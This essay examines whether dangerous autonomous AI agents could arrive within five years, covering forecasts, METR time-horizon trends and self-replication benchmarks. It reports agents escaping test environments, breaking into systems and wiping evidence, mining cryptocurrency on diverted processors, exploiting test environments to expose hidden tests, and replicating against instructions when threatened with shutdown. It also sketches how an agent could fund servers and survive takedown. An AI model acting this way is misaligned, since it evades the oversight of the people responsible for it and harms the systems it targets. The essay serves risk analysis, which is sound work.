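# How soon AI agents could act autonomously and dangerously in the real world, and whether five years is a credible estimate

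## What counts as dangerous autonomy, and what the five-year claim says

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a computer or a machine, without a person directing each step. Most current agents consist of a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) and a fairly simple program around it. The program sends the model a goal and a list of tools, and the model returns text naming an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. The program carries out the action, adds the result to a running record and sends the record back to the model. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or somebody stops it.

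Little separates an agent from a chatbot. Yoshua Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that people could easily give a system like ChatGPT goals and agency, and points to Auto-GPT, an early program that did so. Bengio is a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner, and his warnings come up often in arguments about timelines. His essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) locates the danger in AI that acts in the world with nobody checking whether its actions are acceptable. In September 2026 he told AFP that autonomous agents were the central threat from AI, and gave computer break-ins and the manipulation of people as examples (*'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, The Korea Times, 2026).

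Dangerous real-world autonomy means an AI agent's ability to cause serious harm outside a test while acting without human direction, whether or not a person started it. The five-year claim is that this ability could, or probably will, exist within about five years of the date the claim is made. Both definitions are broad. Serious harm ranges from a hacked server to human extinction, "could" is much weaker than "will", and people have been giving five-year estimates for various developments since at least 2023.

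### Ability, inclination and permission

Whether an agent does harm depends on what it can do, what it tends to do, and what people give it access to. Arguments about AI risk often infer one of these from another, usually by assuming that a very capable system will soon start pursuing its own goals. Newport objects to that inference in *Has AI Gone Rogue?* He observes that Tesla's self-driving software is an extraordinary feat, yet no Tesla has decided to ignore traffic laws to pursue its own goals. Nobody worries that AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts how proteins fold, or Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, will start pursuing its own goals either.

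Newport is right about the logic, but his examples are less reassuring than they look because engineers built each of those systems for one narrow job, with a fixed set of possible outputs. An agent built on a language model receives an open-ended goal and a general-purpose computer, so it can reach the goal in far more ways that its operators would have forbidden had they thought of them.

Permission covers accounts, passwords, money, machinery and the security barriers around them. An agent of modest ability with the administrator's password to a hospital network can do more damage than a brilliant one on an isolated computer. *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？*, an article by 董 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays CNBC reporting that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, blamed the break-outs of summer 2026 mostly on weak security in the software containers meant to hold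 the agents, and denied that the systems had any inner push towards autonomy. Weak security can't be the whole explanation, since it makes no difference until something exploits it. But a forecast of ability isn't enough to predict harm, because harm also depends on permissions, which a company can change in an afternoon, while ability depends on years of research.

A person who sets an agent loose to do harm also poses a different problem from an agent that exceeds its orders. Bengio kept the two apart in a small poll that he invited experts to try on themselves. It concerns superhuman AI, by which he means AI that outperforms people on a vast array of tasks, and it has four parts:

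- A: within ten years, people know how to build such a system at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone deliberately instructs one to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: even if B or C happens, existing defences protect us.

The approximate risk of catastrophe, if nobody takes special precautions, is then

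P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the two routes, malice or misalignment, opens up, assuming they are independent. If, for illustration, A is 50%, B 90%, C 50% and D 80%, the risk is 9.5%. Solving misalignment completely, so that C drops to zero, would reduce the risk only to 9%, because there would still be a 90% chance that someone misuses the system. If malice is rare and B is 10%, solving misalignment cuts the risk from 5.5% to 1%. The benefit of building agents that stay within their orders therefore depends heavily on how likely people are to give them harmful orders.

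The definition of dangerous autonomy covers both routes. An agent that a criminal launches on Monday and that is still choosing its own targets on Thursday is by then acting without human direction. Real cases are often hard to classify. When an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, headlines described it as rogue. "Was this really running amok? No," the academic Alan Woodward told Scientific American, which described an agent that had pursued a cybersecurity benchmark far beyond what its researchers intended. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) went further about a case involving Anthropic's agents, saying that they were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do." Both remarks concern the agents' inclinations and don't change how capable they were, because a break-in takes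 the same skill whether it results from malice or from pursuing a test score too literally.

### Five thresholds

"Dangerous" can mean at least five different things, and the evidence about dates is different for each.

The lowest bar for dangerous autonomy is unauthorised action, where an agent does something to real systems or people that those responsible for it did not permit. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a case during its own trials in 2026. Fortune reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. Such actions hurt their targets, but the kind of harm is familiar. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) reckons that break-ins of all kinds, by criminals, worms and tricksters, already cost the world trillions of dollars a year, and that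 societies largely manage, mainly by finding and patching weaknesses about as fast as attackers find them.

Short-lived independent operation begins when an agent runs for hours or days without its operators' knowledge. The Hugging Face case reached this point too. According to a Politico report of 28 July 2026, which a poster copied into the Physics Forums thread *Agentic-AI/LLM 'misbehavior' or 'going rogue'*, the models were loose on the internet for more than four days. OpenAI failed to detect the activity for days. At this level the agent has no resources of its own, so it stops once somebody notices and shuts off the computers it is using.

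Sustained independent operation removes that dependence. The agent obtains money and computing power, copies itself to other machines and keeps the copies running (autonomous replication), and survives ordinary countermeasures such as closed accounts, blocked payments and seized servers. There is no public example. A full one might be an agent that earns money through online fraud or freelance programming, rents servers from a dozen providers under false names, and starts two new copies whenever a provider shuts one down. An experimental agent called ROME did a small part of this. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* reports that ROME took graphics processors its researchers had set aside for its training and used them to mine cryptocurrency, without instruction or authorisation. ROME obtained resources only in a limited sense, because the processors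 already belonged to its developers, and it did not show that it could keep them, because the traffic set off a burst of security alerts at Alibaba Cloud's firewall.

"Large physical effects" means harm in the physical world on the scale of a disaster, such as cutting the electricity to a large region for weeks. An agent would not need a body to do this, since it might work through the grid's control systems. Bengio argues that an AI with a command of language but no robotics could pay or influence people to act for it, and that organised crime would probably carry out well-paid jobs without knowing that the client was an AI. Such a plan could fail in many ways, for instance if the people hired were incompetent or talked to the police, but human criminals who work through intermediaries face the same problems and sometimes succeed.

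Material self-sufficiency, where AI systems maintain their own power, chips and machines with no human labour, is by far the highest bar. The mines, refineries, chip factories, power stations and repair shops behind a data centre would all have to be still working a decade after the last employee left. Nothing close to this exists. The threshold concerns whether AI systems could do without people, not whether they could hurt them. A system that wrecked the human economy before reaching it would eventually stop working as its parts wore out, but a reckless system, or one following the orders of someone who didn't care, might do so anyway. The lack of self-sufficiency is therefore a weaker safeguard than it first appears.

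These are in rough order of difficulty, but an agent need not go through them in order. Someone who wants a blackout can use an agent to attack the power grid even if the agent has never earned money or copied itself. In that case, large physical effects come before sustained independent operation.

Sourbut sorts rogue activity into four types, which correspond to the lower part of this scale. Breaking in, or accessing a system without its owners' authorisation, is a form of unauthorised action. Breaking out of containment opens the way to short-lived independent operation. Both have happened, and Sourbut calls the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, "hypothetical but perhaps nearby". Full escape is the nearest match for sustained independent operation. Infiltration fits less neatly, and picturing a rogue agent as one on the run overlooks it. An agent that works against an organisation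 from the inside may never have to rent a server or earn money, because the organisation pays for the electricity. A rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running inside an AI company without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible, has access to some of the best computers in the world and no obvious reason to leave.

AI companies' early safety policies covered something close to sustained independent operation. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, listed early signs of autonomous replication, defined as success on half of a set of test tasks, as one trigger for stricter safeguards. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, included a level for models that could acquire resources by themselves and use them to run more copies on rented hardware. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 tracked "model autonomy" as a category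 of risk. The emphasis has since moved towards AI that automates AI research. A RAND study, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), identifies this as a key threshold in Anthropic's policy. The old replication thresholds usefully tied a named ability to a test and a consequence, but they measured performance in a laboratory, where no cloud provider was trying to close the agent's account.

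### Who has named five years, and for what

In the 2023 FAQ, Bengio wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his estimate for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, and he described the new range as a 95% confidence interval. Five years is the early end of that range. If the remaining 5% is split evenly between earlier and later dates, he was giving superhuman AI about a 2.5% chance of arriving before 2028.

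The same document discusses an agent called Chaos-GPT, which somebody had set up as a joke and told to destroy humanity. Bengio granted that the AI of the day was not competent enough to wreak havoc, but asked, "what about 5 or 10 years from now?" He was asking about an agent that a person deliberately directs to do harm, and he gave no probability. In October 2025 he made a forecast, telling the Wall Street Journal that major risks from AI could arrive in five to ten years and urging people to prepare in case they came sooner.

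The other well-known statement comes from David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds speculative science. In January 2026 he told the Guardian that within five years machines would do most economically valuable work, better and more cheaply than people. This is firmer than anything Bengio said, but it concerns economic ability rather than dangerous autonomy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could excel at a wide range of paid tasks and still lack the independent pursuit of goals that worries safety researchers. They add that AI well short of general human ability may already be dangerous in areas such as hacking, biology and persuasion. Dalrymple's forecast about work could therefore prove right or wrong without settling whether dangerous agents will exist by 2031.

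Starker warnings followed in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade, as 董 recounts. The BBC asked Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, whether the chance of that within ten years exceeded 10%, and he replied that 10% was not unreasonable. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Bengio wrote in a blog post of 11 September that AI systems already had the hacking and persuasive skill to act against human interests in seriously harmful ways, and that recent incidents showed them planning over days or weeks.

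| Who and when | What is to exist or happen | Strength of the wording | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, 2023 | Superhuman AI | 95% interval of 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| Bengio, 2023 | An agent able to wreak havoc on a person's orders | An open question | 2028 to 2033 |
| Bengio, October 2025 | "Major risks" from AI | Could | 2030 to 2035 |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | Machines do most economically valuable work | Will | January 2031 |
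| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Might | About 2030 |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | 10% is not unreasonable | September 2036 |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Meaningful risk | "Very near term", no date |

None of these people specified one of the five thresholds. Superhuman AI might meet most of them at once, "major risks" might refer to any of them, and the extinction warnings presuppose physical effects on the largest scale. Together, their statements don't show agreement that dangerous autonomy is five years away, because they answer different questions.

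### What would make the claim testable

Judging the five-year estimate requires first choosing a threshold for dangerous autonomy, because the answer can differ by years even between neighbouring thresholds. A 2023 prediction that agents would take unauthorised action on real systems within five years came true with about two years to spare. The same prediction about sustained independent operation is still unresolved, and a prediction of material self-sufficiency looks very unlikely to come true by 2028.

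Even people who agree on a threshold may mean different stages of its arrival. In a RAND study, Sarma and colleagues distinguish the point when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it) from its deployment in widely used products and from the start of measurable change in society. When factories in the United States adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged by two to four decades. A computer scientist who predicts general AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be correct. Sarma and colleagues also warn against relying on past delays, since software spreads almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and a capable enough system might help deploy itself.

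Capability, the first of those stages, matters more for dangerous autonomy than it does for jobs. An economy changes when millions of people use a technology, but sustained independent operation requires only one agent that can keep itself running, and an agent that escapes has in effect deployed itself. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety measures to be based on capability, without waiting for wide use. But capability is the hardest stage to observe from outside. A company may have a system for months before telling anyone, and according to the RAND study, controlled tests probably can't settle whether a system has the broad, real-world abilities of most concern.

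The deadline for a five-year claim depends on when the claim was made. A claim from 2023 falls due in 2028, and one made now, in December 2026, falls due in December 2031. A forecaster who says "five years" in both 2023 and 2026 has moved the date three years later, even though the estimate sounds unchanged. That may be reasonable if the second claim refers to a higher threshold, but the forecaster should say so.

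The five-year claim also depends on whether it means "could" or "probably will". Suppose one forecaster gives sustained independent operation a 10% chance by the end of 2031 and another gives it 60%. If it has not arrived by then, the evidence mildly favours the first forecaster, by 2.25 to 1 (90% against 40%), but doesn't refute the second. If it has arrived, the evidence favours the second by 6 to 1. A "could" with no probability attached is compatible with either forecast, and with 1%, so no outcome in 2031 would count against it. It may still be a good reason to act, and Bengio rests much of his case on the argument that even a small probability deserves attention when the loss would be enormous. That argument is about how to prepare, and it gives almost no information about when such agents will arrive.

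An absence of incidents by 2031 also wouldn't prove that agents lacked the ability. Bengio's formula has a separate term for defences, P(D), which may be high. Agents might be able to sustain themselves even if cloud providers and police catch every one that tries, or if no agent is inclined to try and nobody orders one to. A falsifiable version of the claim would be roughly that by December 2031, an agent will probably have kept copies of itself running for several months, on computing it paid for itself, while people tried to shut it down, either in the real world or in a test realistic enough to include such people.

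## How the length of tasks that agents can finish has grown

The most widely cited measurement of how much AI agents can do on their own comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR times skilled people on a task, then tests whether an agent can do it too. Its chart of the results has shaped the debate over when dangerous agents could arrive. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits the chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI, including Bengio's.

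According to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), agents often have the skill and knowledge for each step of a task but struggle to string many steps together. METR therefore chose task length as its measure, and the length at which agents start to fail is a reasonable gauge of their ability.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks. Each has written instructions, for example to implement a function or train a classifier, and a program that scores the result without human judgment.

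METR then pays people to do the tasks as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task typically receives about four human attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For the 29% of tasks without usable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

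Next the agent attempts every task six times, within limits on time and on how much text it can generate. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and rescore them. Each run then counts as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the agent took.

The last step is to fit a curve. If t is the time a person needs and p(t) is the agent's chance of success, METR assumes that

log [p(t) / (1 − p(t))] = α − β log₂(t)

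and picks the α and β that best match the agent's record. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, which is zero when the chance is 50%. α reflects the agent's ability, and β is the amount by which the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the two sides are zero, or 2^(α/β).

An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the left side must equal log 4, about 1.39. The 80% horizon is therefore shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts (tdo, 2025), reports METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio is about 5.5, which gives a β of about 0.57. The 80% horizon is so much shorter because success declines gradually as tasks get longer. With this slope, GPT-5 would succeed at about 66% of one-hour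 tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, not how long the agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

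### How fast the horizon has doubled

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It revised its task collection in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling times under both versions. Confidence intervals are in brackets where METR gives them.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
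| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days, with the old estimates for models before 2023 |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has been faster in recent years whichever tasks METR uses to measure it. A doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, while a doubling every 131 days (a little over four months) multiplies it by almost seven.

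Some of the difference between the columns comes from the new tasks, though. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an early model, by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for the later GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks it probably drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty. The revision also doesn't independently confirm the first result, since the two collections share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out.

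Other measures provide some evidence that the speed-up is real but narrow. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which suits reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries a task many times and a score reinforces whatever worked. Progress on tasks without such a score may not have sped up as much.

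METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), reports tests of public models on work relevant to AI research. The new task collection includes more open-ended tasks, and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold per year.

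The earlier figures allow a rough check. METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart in December 2025, and its revised estimate for that model is 5 hours 20 minutes. A 40-hour week is 7.5 times as long, or 2.9 doublings. Over the eleven months between the two publications, that is one doubling every 3.8 months. The comparison mixes two sets of tasks, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

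### From a working week to a working year

If the horizon is now about 40 hours, the time it will take to reach a longer length is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(new length in hours / 40). *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of software, counts 167 hours in a working month and 2,000 in a working year. The horizon would therefore have to double 2.1 times to reach a month-long task and 5.6 times to reach a year-long one.

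Reaching the same lengths at 80% reliability takes longer. If the 80% horizon is still 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, each target moves back by about 2.5 doublings. Counting from late November 2026 gives these dates:

| Task length and success rate | Doublings needed | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% | 2.1 | 7 months (mid-2027) | 14 months (early 2028) |
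| Working month, 80% | 4.5 | 16 months (spring 2028) | 32 months (summer 2029) |
| Working year, 50% | 5.6 | 20 months (summer 2028) | 40 months (early 2030) |
| Working year, 80% | 8.1 | 29 months (spring 2029) | 57 months (summer 2031) |

All eight dates fall before December 2031, when a five-year period starting today would end. The 50% horizon would miss a working year by then only if the doubling time lengthened to more than ten months, about three times the latest figure. The 80% horizon would miss it with a doubling time of about seven and a half months, only slightly longer than the long-run average.

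The dates depend less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If the true horizon today were 20 hours, every target would be one doubling further away, so the dates would slip by 3.6 months in one column and seven in the other. An error of the same proportion in the doubling time would shift the dates much more, because it applies to every doubling. The largest assumption is that the trend continues at all. *The Customer Is the Builder* presents its own crossing dates on that condition, and its error bands cover the choice of models but not the choice of tasks.

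METR found that an exponential curve fits the data for models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date). METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because growth shows no sign of slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, as METR itself says, so the data so far would look much the same whether or not growth later levels off.

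Growth could slow down or speed up. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January revision, expected growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. A small budget can grow tenfold quickly, but one that is already a large part of total spending can grow only about as fast as the total. The November figure of 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet, but the forecast period runs through 2027. Growth could also speed up because AI may be accelerating AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

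### How reliable the scale is for long tasks

The 40-hour figure is uncertain because METR has few tasks at the top of the scale, and the best agents solve many of them. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. When an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR has very little data for estimating the upper end of the curve.

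The error ranges have widened as the estimates have grown. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 hours 20 minutes, with a range from just under 3 hours to about 12. Opus 4.6 appeared two and a half months later with an estimate of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. She notes that the collection had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, four of them reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

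Cheating also made the horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tried with the same basic setup. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests its final answer would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Although these runs don't show skill at the intended task, they do show some skill at getting around restrictions, which may be more relevant to dangerous autonomy.

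METR's longer tasks ease the first problem but make it harder to know how long the tasks take people. Even in the January collection, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal reports that the human times in the November collection are mostly estimates. Measured times are hard to get because a single attempt at a month-long task would cost a month of a professional's pay and might fail.

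*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the older analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the latest rate, horizons grow by that factor in a little over four months, so this kind of error hardly affects a five-year forecast.

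ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, which would bias the doubling time. The recorded times for hard tasks would then be too short compared with those for easy ones, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. METR's own main caveat concerns the level of the estimates. Its contractors are new to each project, so they probably take longer than somebody who already knows it. A 40-hour horizon is therefore closer to a week's work by a new hire than by the person who wrote the code.

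METR's formula assumes that every doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by an equal amount. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question this assumption. They dropped it and estimated the relationship between human time and difficulty from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They then fitted their statistical models to some families of tasks and predicted the results on the others. Their best estimates were more accurate than those from a variant of METR's method on all twelve measures they used.

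In METR's collection, the difficulty of a task for an AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on the chart.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and for the strongest models their curves nearly coincide with the baseline. They also calculated an ability score for each model without using hours, and after rescaling it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. The chart therefore seems to track a real and steady rise in ability, but its conversion of that ability into hours is doubtful.

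The conversion matters most for long tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian analysed only tasks of up to about 30 hours. They see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the same line. If difficulty levels off between a week and a year, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, agents that master week-long projects could do year-long ones soon afterwards. If difficulty rises more steeply, perhaps because long projects depend on judgment and on recovering from early mistakes, the horizon could stall at a few weeks even while ability keeps rising at its old pace. The dates in the table above would be too late in the first case and too early in the second.

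Agents have sometimes done far better than their horizons would suggest. Cotra writes that by March 2026 they had built an imperfect web browser and an imperfect C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions), projects that would take a person many weeks or months. Agents may have done so well because both projects had very precise specifications, which few projects outside software have.

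### Tasks that need judgment

In its November update, METR added tasks that no program can score. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers might want to use. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

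The models are improving at this too. Faisal reports that METR rated the test designs of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar". The improvement is hard to measure more precisely, because there are only a few such tasks and a panel's verdict of "borderline" can't be converted into hours and projected to 2028. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks were "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

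The weakness probably extends well beyond designing tests. METR found earlier that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people assess the whole result instead of a program scoring it. Code that passes every automatic test may still be unfit to use. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on OpenAI's and Google's own internal work are dozens of times shorter than the METR trend implies.

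The gap between agents' skill at checkable work and their judgment affects some dangerous abilities more than others. Breaking into a server is very easy to check, since a password either works or doesn't, and an agent can keep trying until one does. Companies can train agents for this kind of skill the same way they train them to program. Deciding whether a supplier has become suspicious, or whether to lie low for a month, gives no quick signal of success. If judgment continues to lag, agents should become dangerously good at breaking into computers well before they can stay in hiding for long.

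### Why no horizon marks the start of danger

METR prioritizes measuring models when the result will help assess the risks of autonomy, so the horizon is meant to be relevant to danger. But nobody has established a horizon, in hours or months, that corresponds to any of the five thresholds.

Unauthorised action requires no particular horizon. An agent with a password it should not have can delete a database in seconds. Short-lived independent operation does not require a horizon of a few days either, because the horizon measures how hard an agent's work is rather than how long the agent runs. The models in the Hugging Face case operated independently for more than four days, but they might have spent that time on a long series of short tasks.

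The trend seems most relevant to the threshold of sustained independent operation, but even there it is unclear how a time horizon translates into that ability. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. To keep running on rented servers, an agent might mostly need to do short, separate jobs, such as paying a bill, answering an email or moving a copy of itself to another machine. It would then need high reliability on short tasks more than a long horizon. An agent with a 99% chance of completing each job, and no way to recover from a mistake, would complete 100 jobs in a row only 37% of the time. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks. Extending GPT-5's curve to an agent with a 40-hour horizon suggests a 99% horizon of only about nine minutes. This picture is too pessimistic, because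 real agents can often notice a mistake and try again, but it shows how far a 40-hour horizon is from dependable operation.

A criminal who uses agents to attack others is in the opposite position, because one success may make up for many failures. On the same curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would already complete about 24% of month-long tasks and 4% of year-long ones. Twenty-five tries at a year-long task would give a 64% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent, but they are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of one model on one task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. An agent that fails at a task once will probably fail again, so repeated attempts help less than the 64% figure suggests, and trying more targets may help more.

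The tasks also come mostly from software work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. For video understanding, METR found that the time a task takes a human was a poor predictor of whether the AI would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also suggest that human time may not be the right measure of difficulty for robots at all. A person can pick up a screw in a second but may need an hour to multiply long columns of figures, which has always been the easier job for machines. We therefore can't forecast large physical effects or material self-sufficiency from a trend in software tasks, however long those tasks become.

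## Laboratory tests of the skills an agent needs to survive on its own

Time horizons measure general skill at software work. Several research groups have also tested the specific skills an agent needs to keep operating on its own: obtaining money and computing power, copying itself, and keeping the copies running.

To copy itself, an agent needs the weights of its model, which are the very large set of numbers that make up the model. It also needs the program around the model, the agent's instructions and the software that runs the model, all on a machine with enough memory. An agent built on Claude or GPT would first have to steal its own weights, because the developers keep them secret. An agent built on an open-weight model would not have to steal them, because anyone can download them.

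The skills also depend on one another. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on whether such agents are feasible, describes two linked loops in which an agent's income pays for the computing it runs on, and savings above a certain amount pay for another copy. Once there are several copies, the line can survive the loss of any one of them. A major obstacle is that an agent has no legal identity, which makes ordinary banking difficult.

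An agent would need little money to keep itself running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of a machine that can run a small but capable open-weight model at $1 to $2 an hour, so each copy would have to earn $720 to $1,440 in a 30-day month. An agent could avoid the rent by breaking into other people's machines, but it would then have to go unnoticed on them. An agent that is poor at either earning money or hiding might still survive by relying more on the other.

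### Tests of separate skills

The best-known set of tests is RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute uses it to track new models. RepliBench divides replication into 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, setting up a copy on new computers, and keeping it there. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing from a cloud provider.

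Testing each skill separately lets researchers measure it without releasing an agent into the real world. It also shows where an agent is weak, whereas in a test of the whole sequence, an agent that fails the first step is never tested on the later ones. But researchers can't tell from separate scores whether an agent could perform the steps one after another.

In the 2025 paper, Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. A score like this doesn't show that an agent is reliable. If the attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds only 6.7% of the time will reach 50% on this measure. Ten attempts may be realistic for renting a server, but ten failed identity checks in a row would probably make a bank suspicious.

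The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that across 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, which come early in the process, but struggled to copy themselves onto that computing power and keep their access to it.

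The money and computing tasks resemble ordinary online errands, which models have seen many times, whereas keeping access requires preparing for something that hasn't happened yet. This may explain why models do better at making money than at moving files, which looks easier. The tests also simplify the real tasks, which probably helps models most in the early stages, where a real agent would face companies with fraud departments.

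*SOCK* (2025), another benchmark of self-replication, also found significant obstacles to making copies that last. Models lost track of earlier information and made poor decisions when several agents had to work together.

The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a model with a perfect RepliBench score might still be unable to replicate in the real world, and might never try. The Institute had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously.

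### Tests of copying from start to finish

In 2025, Pan and colleagues asked an agent to produce a working copy of itself in a single run. The agent ran on a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family and had direct access to the target machine. It succeeded in 70% of attempts, so software that anyone could download could already copy itself when nothing blocked it.

In its 2025 risk report, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested whether agents would copy themselves without being told to. The agents ran an online service with a varying workload, and launching more copies was one way to handle it. Larger models within a family tended to replicate more, but some of the most capable models stayed within their limits. Threatening agents with shutdown could make them replicate again, even when their instructions prohibited it.

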